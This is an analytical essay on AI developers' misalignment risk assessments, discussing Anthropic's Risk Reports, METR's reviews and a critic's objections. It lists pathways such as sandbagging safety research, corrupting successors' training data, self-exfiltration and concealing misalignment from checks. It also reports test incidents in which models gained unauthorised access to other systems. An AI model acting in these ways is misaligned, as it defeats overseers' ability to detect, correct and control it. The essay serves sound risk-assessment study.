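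Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they can't all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor initially gives hidden misalignment a 20% chance, then runs four checks on the model. An aligned model passes every check, while a misaligned one passes each check a third of the time. If the checks are independent, a misaligned model passes all four only once in 81 attempts, so a model that passes all four has about a 0.3% chance of being misaligned.

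Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide its misalignment well enough to pass any check. The chance of misalignment after four passes is then 2.7%, about nine times higher. After twenty passes it would still be 2.4%, so more checks of the same kind barely help.

Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that models are bad at concealment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. Thezvi thinks the assumption is probably true of current models, but he has doubts about the evidence for it and expects it to become less reliable as models improve.

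He also objects to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, because a company that failed to notice such widespread misbehaviour would probably have safeguards that were working badly too. The formula's third factor therefore depends on its first. If safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm but would stop only 20% when misalignment has gone unnoticed, using the normal figure understates the harm by a factor of eight.

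Thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition, but says he wouldn't know how to measure its terms or use the sum. That is a fair objection to using the formula for calculation. The formula is still useful for locating disagreements, since he can accept what Anthropic says about known misalignment while rejecting what it says about safeguards.

### Eight pathways

Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. In two, the model could weaken safety research by making too little effort or by undermining particular projects. In another two, it could influence its successors by leaving flaws in code or by corrupting their training data. It might also copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. In the last two, it could interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

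Anthropic assesses the risk from each pathway separately, after making its general claims about misalignment. It also divides its claim about safeguards by whether a harm is reversible and whether it comes from use inside or outside the company. It treats a general lack of effort on safety research as a special case. These divisions make sense because safeguards that depend on noticing and correcting a problem are useful only if the harm can be undone.

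A list of pathways to harm can become incomplete even if the model stays much the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5, and said that general availability opened new pathways. It still rated the alignment risk as low.

The claim that the eight pathways are sufficient is the hardest to check, because evidence about the listed pathways reveals little about any that are missing. Thezvi argues that handling eight dangers successfully would be reassuring about a ninth only if the developer had not prepared for those eight in particular. Anthropic designed its defences with the listed pathways in mind, so those pathways are a poor sample of the dangers that might surprise it.

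He also finds the scope too narrow in two ways. Anthropic's three main dangers do not include cyberattacks. Its definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes, so the first part of the assessment mainly covers deliberate harm. But he thinks most of the harm in the events around the Hugging Face breach was incidental to the agents' goals.

Neither problem is unique to Anthropic. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers make their own list of pathways and compare it with the developer's.

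Anthropic names four limitations of its assessment:

- Models may be better at concealment than it believes.
- Their capabilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and do more harm, than it expects.

All four limitations would make the estimate lower than the true risk, so an assessor who took them seriously would raise the estimate as well as widen the range around it.

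### From "very low" to "low"

According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims imply that the risk from the listed pathways is very low, but the company raised its rating to low in case its reasoning was wrong. He points out that the total could not have been lower anyway, because Anthropic rates one part of it, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low. In its September report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it changed the rating from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty.

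Adjusting the estimate for uncertainty is better than reporting the central estimate and mentioning the uncertainty in a footnote. But "very low" and "low" are not defined amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the adjustment doubled the estimate or multiplied it by a hundred. Anthropic had also described the alignment risk as low in June, which makes the size of the change harder to judge.

Anthropic has also corrected an older rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's safeguards on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February *Risk Report*. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a possible source of risk in the report, which had the same effect as rating their risk at zero.

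Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised the rating for February from very low to low. It also concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have similar problems it didn't know about. That inference is reasonable, because an overlooked source of risk is evidence about how thoroughly the company had searched.

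Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The first search, of about 141,000 records, found three. The fourth was in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic found this set only while gathering material for an outside review by METR, before the reviewers had read anything.

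The company then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but finding four known incidents again doesn't prove that the search finds nearly all such incidents. A search that catches 70% of incidents would catch all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 24%).

### What the outside reviewers could see

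METR has reviewed two parts of the August *Risk Report*, with different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

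Reviewers who see only the developer's account can judge whether its conclusions follow from the facts it reports, but they cannot discover that it has left out a set of records. If they had reviewed February's report this way, they would have had little chance of learning about the missing filters.

Anthropic also asked Claude, its own AI model, to review the misalignment assessment, and published the review. Claude warned that Anthropic's training might have made its models look good in the alignment assessment without making them equally well behaved elsewhere. Thezvi shares this concern. The objection is worth considering regardless of its source, but a favourable verdict from Claude would have been weak evidence, because the assessment was partly about whether to trust models like Claude.

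Anthropic shared a private version of its report and a large amount of unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research.

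Those two conclusions are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. Someone comparing the present risk from several companies needs the first conclusion, and someone deciding whether Anthropic should prepare stronger safeguards needs the second. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Thezvi similarly summarizes METR as questioning the *Risk Report*'s method while affirming that the risk is low.

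Disputes over a threshold are harder to settle if its wording changes. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological weapons in the same report. Thezvi has no serious objection to the new research threshold, but worries that the biological one now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects that a developer would find a way to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He thinks developers should generally keep to the threshold even then, because rules are set in advance to restrain people who will later be under pressure to release a model.

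### When the proxies disagree

Model 2 shows how much an assessment can depend on the choice of proxy. It scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On an index of general capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month's progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a broad range of other skills. An assessor using only the index would treat the two models as nearly the same, but would probably ask for a new assessment after seeing the research test.

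METR had a similar problem with a single model and a single kind of measurement. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging them would not help, because at most one can be right and the others could pull the average away from it.

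A company could still use the three figures to make some decisions. If it wanted extra supervision for any agent with a time horizon above one day, and all three figures were above one day, the disagreement wouldn't matter. If only some were, the company would have to decide without knowing whether the agent was over the limit, perhaps by supervising it until someone produced a better measurement.

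Even a reliable time horizon would show how long a task Sol can usually complete, but not whether Sol would take harmful actions along the way. It would also reveal little about later models. This kind of test becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that completes almost every task provides little evidence about how it would do on longer ones.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

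Experiments with people come closer to measuring harm than benchmarks do. In one randomised trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others without. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The participants were split almost evenly, so these percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, with ten people succeeding against five, the difference could plausibly have been due to chance.

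The researchers also estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices with AI might therefore have been about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. The main result looks slightly unfavourable to AI and the estimate per task slightly favourable, but both are consistent with AI making no difference.

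The models in the trial were from about the same time as ChatGPT agent, so the result is relevant to OpenAI's decision to rate the agent High. The interval includes a substantial benefit to novices, so the precaution may have been necessary, but the trial doesn't show that the agent deserved the rating.

The trial is much less informative about the models of late 2026. An assessor can't use 2.62 as an upper bound for a newer model, since the interval reflects only uncertainty about the old ones, not later improvement. The result also doesn't cover people who already have laboratory training, who may need different help. To measure what current models add, someone would have to repeat the trial, preferably with more participants or with tasks that more of them could complete.

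### Comparison with an older model

The EU's Code of Practice allows a form of read-across, in which developers can skip some of this work when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model.

Apart from benchmark scores, the provision covers only differences that the developer foresees or knows of, so a difference that nobody has looked for does not prevent a new model from qualifying. If a developer has never tested either model's tendency to exceed its permissions, it knows of no difference between them in this respect, and the new model can qualify.

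ChatGPT agent shows why the developer must look beyond benchmarks. OpenAI listed wider access for users and the ability to use a computer terminal among the agent's new risks, even though its scores on tests of dangerous abilities were close to o3's. Judged by those scores alone, the two would have seemed similarly safe. A developer applying the Code's test to such an agent would have to consider the new risks too, and might well conclude that the agent did not qualify. The comparison of Model 2 with Mythos 5 would similarly depend on whether the developer considered the research test relevant.

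The comparison also carries over mistakes in the older model's assessment. A developer that used one of Anthropic's February models as a reference for biological risk would have relied on an assessment that left out the feedback platforms. When a developer corrects a model's rating, it should therefore check every later model it approved by comparison with that model.

Anthropic reasons similarly about misalignment, treating its experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones. Its own list of limitations includes a reason for caution: a propensity that changes suddenly as models grow would be absent from the earlier model and present in its successor.

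For Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a less demanding comparison. It held its judgement of the model's biological risk "with some uncertainty" and released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Keeping the same safeguards makes sense even if one model is more dangerous than the other, provided they are strong enough for that model.
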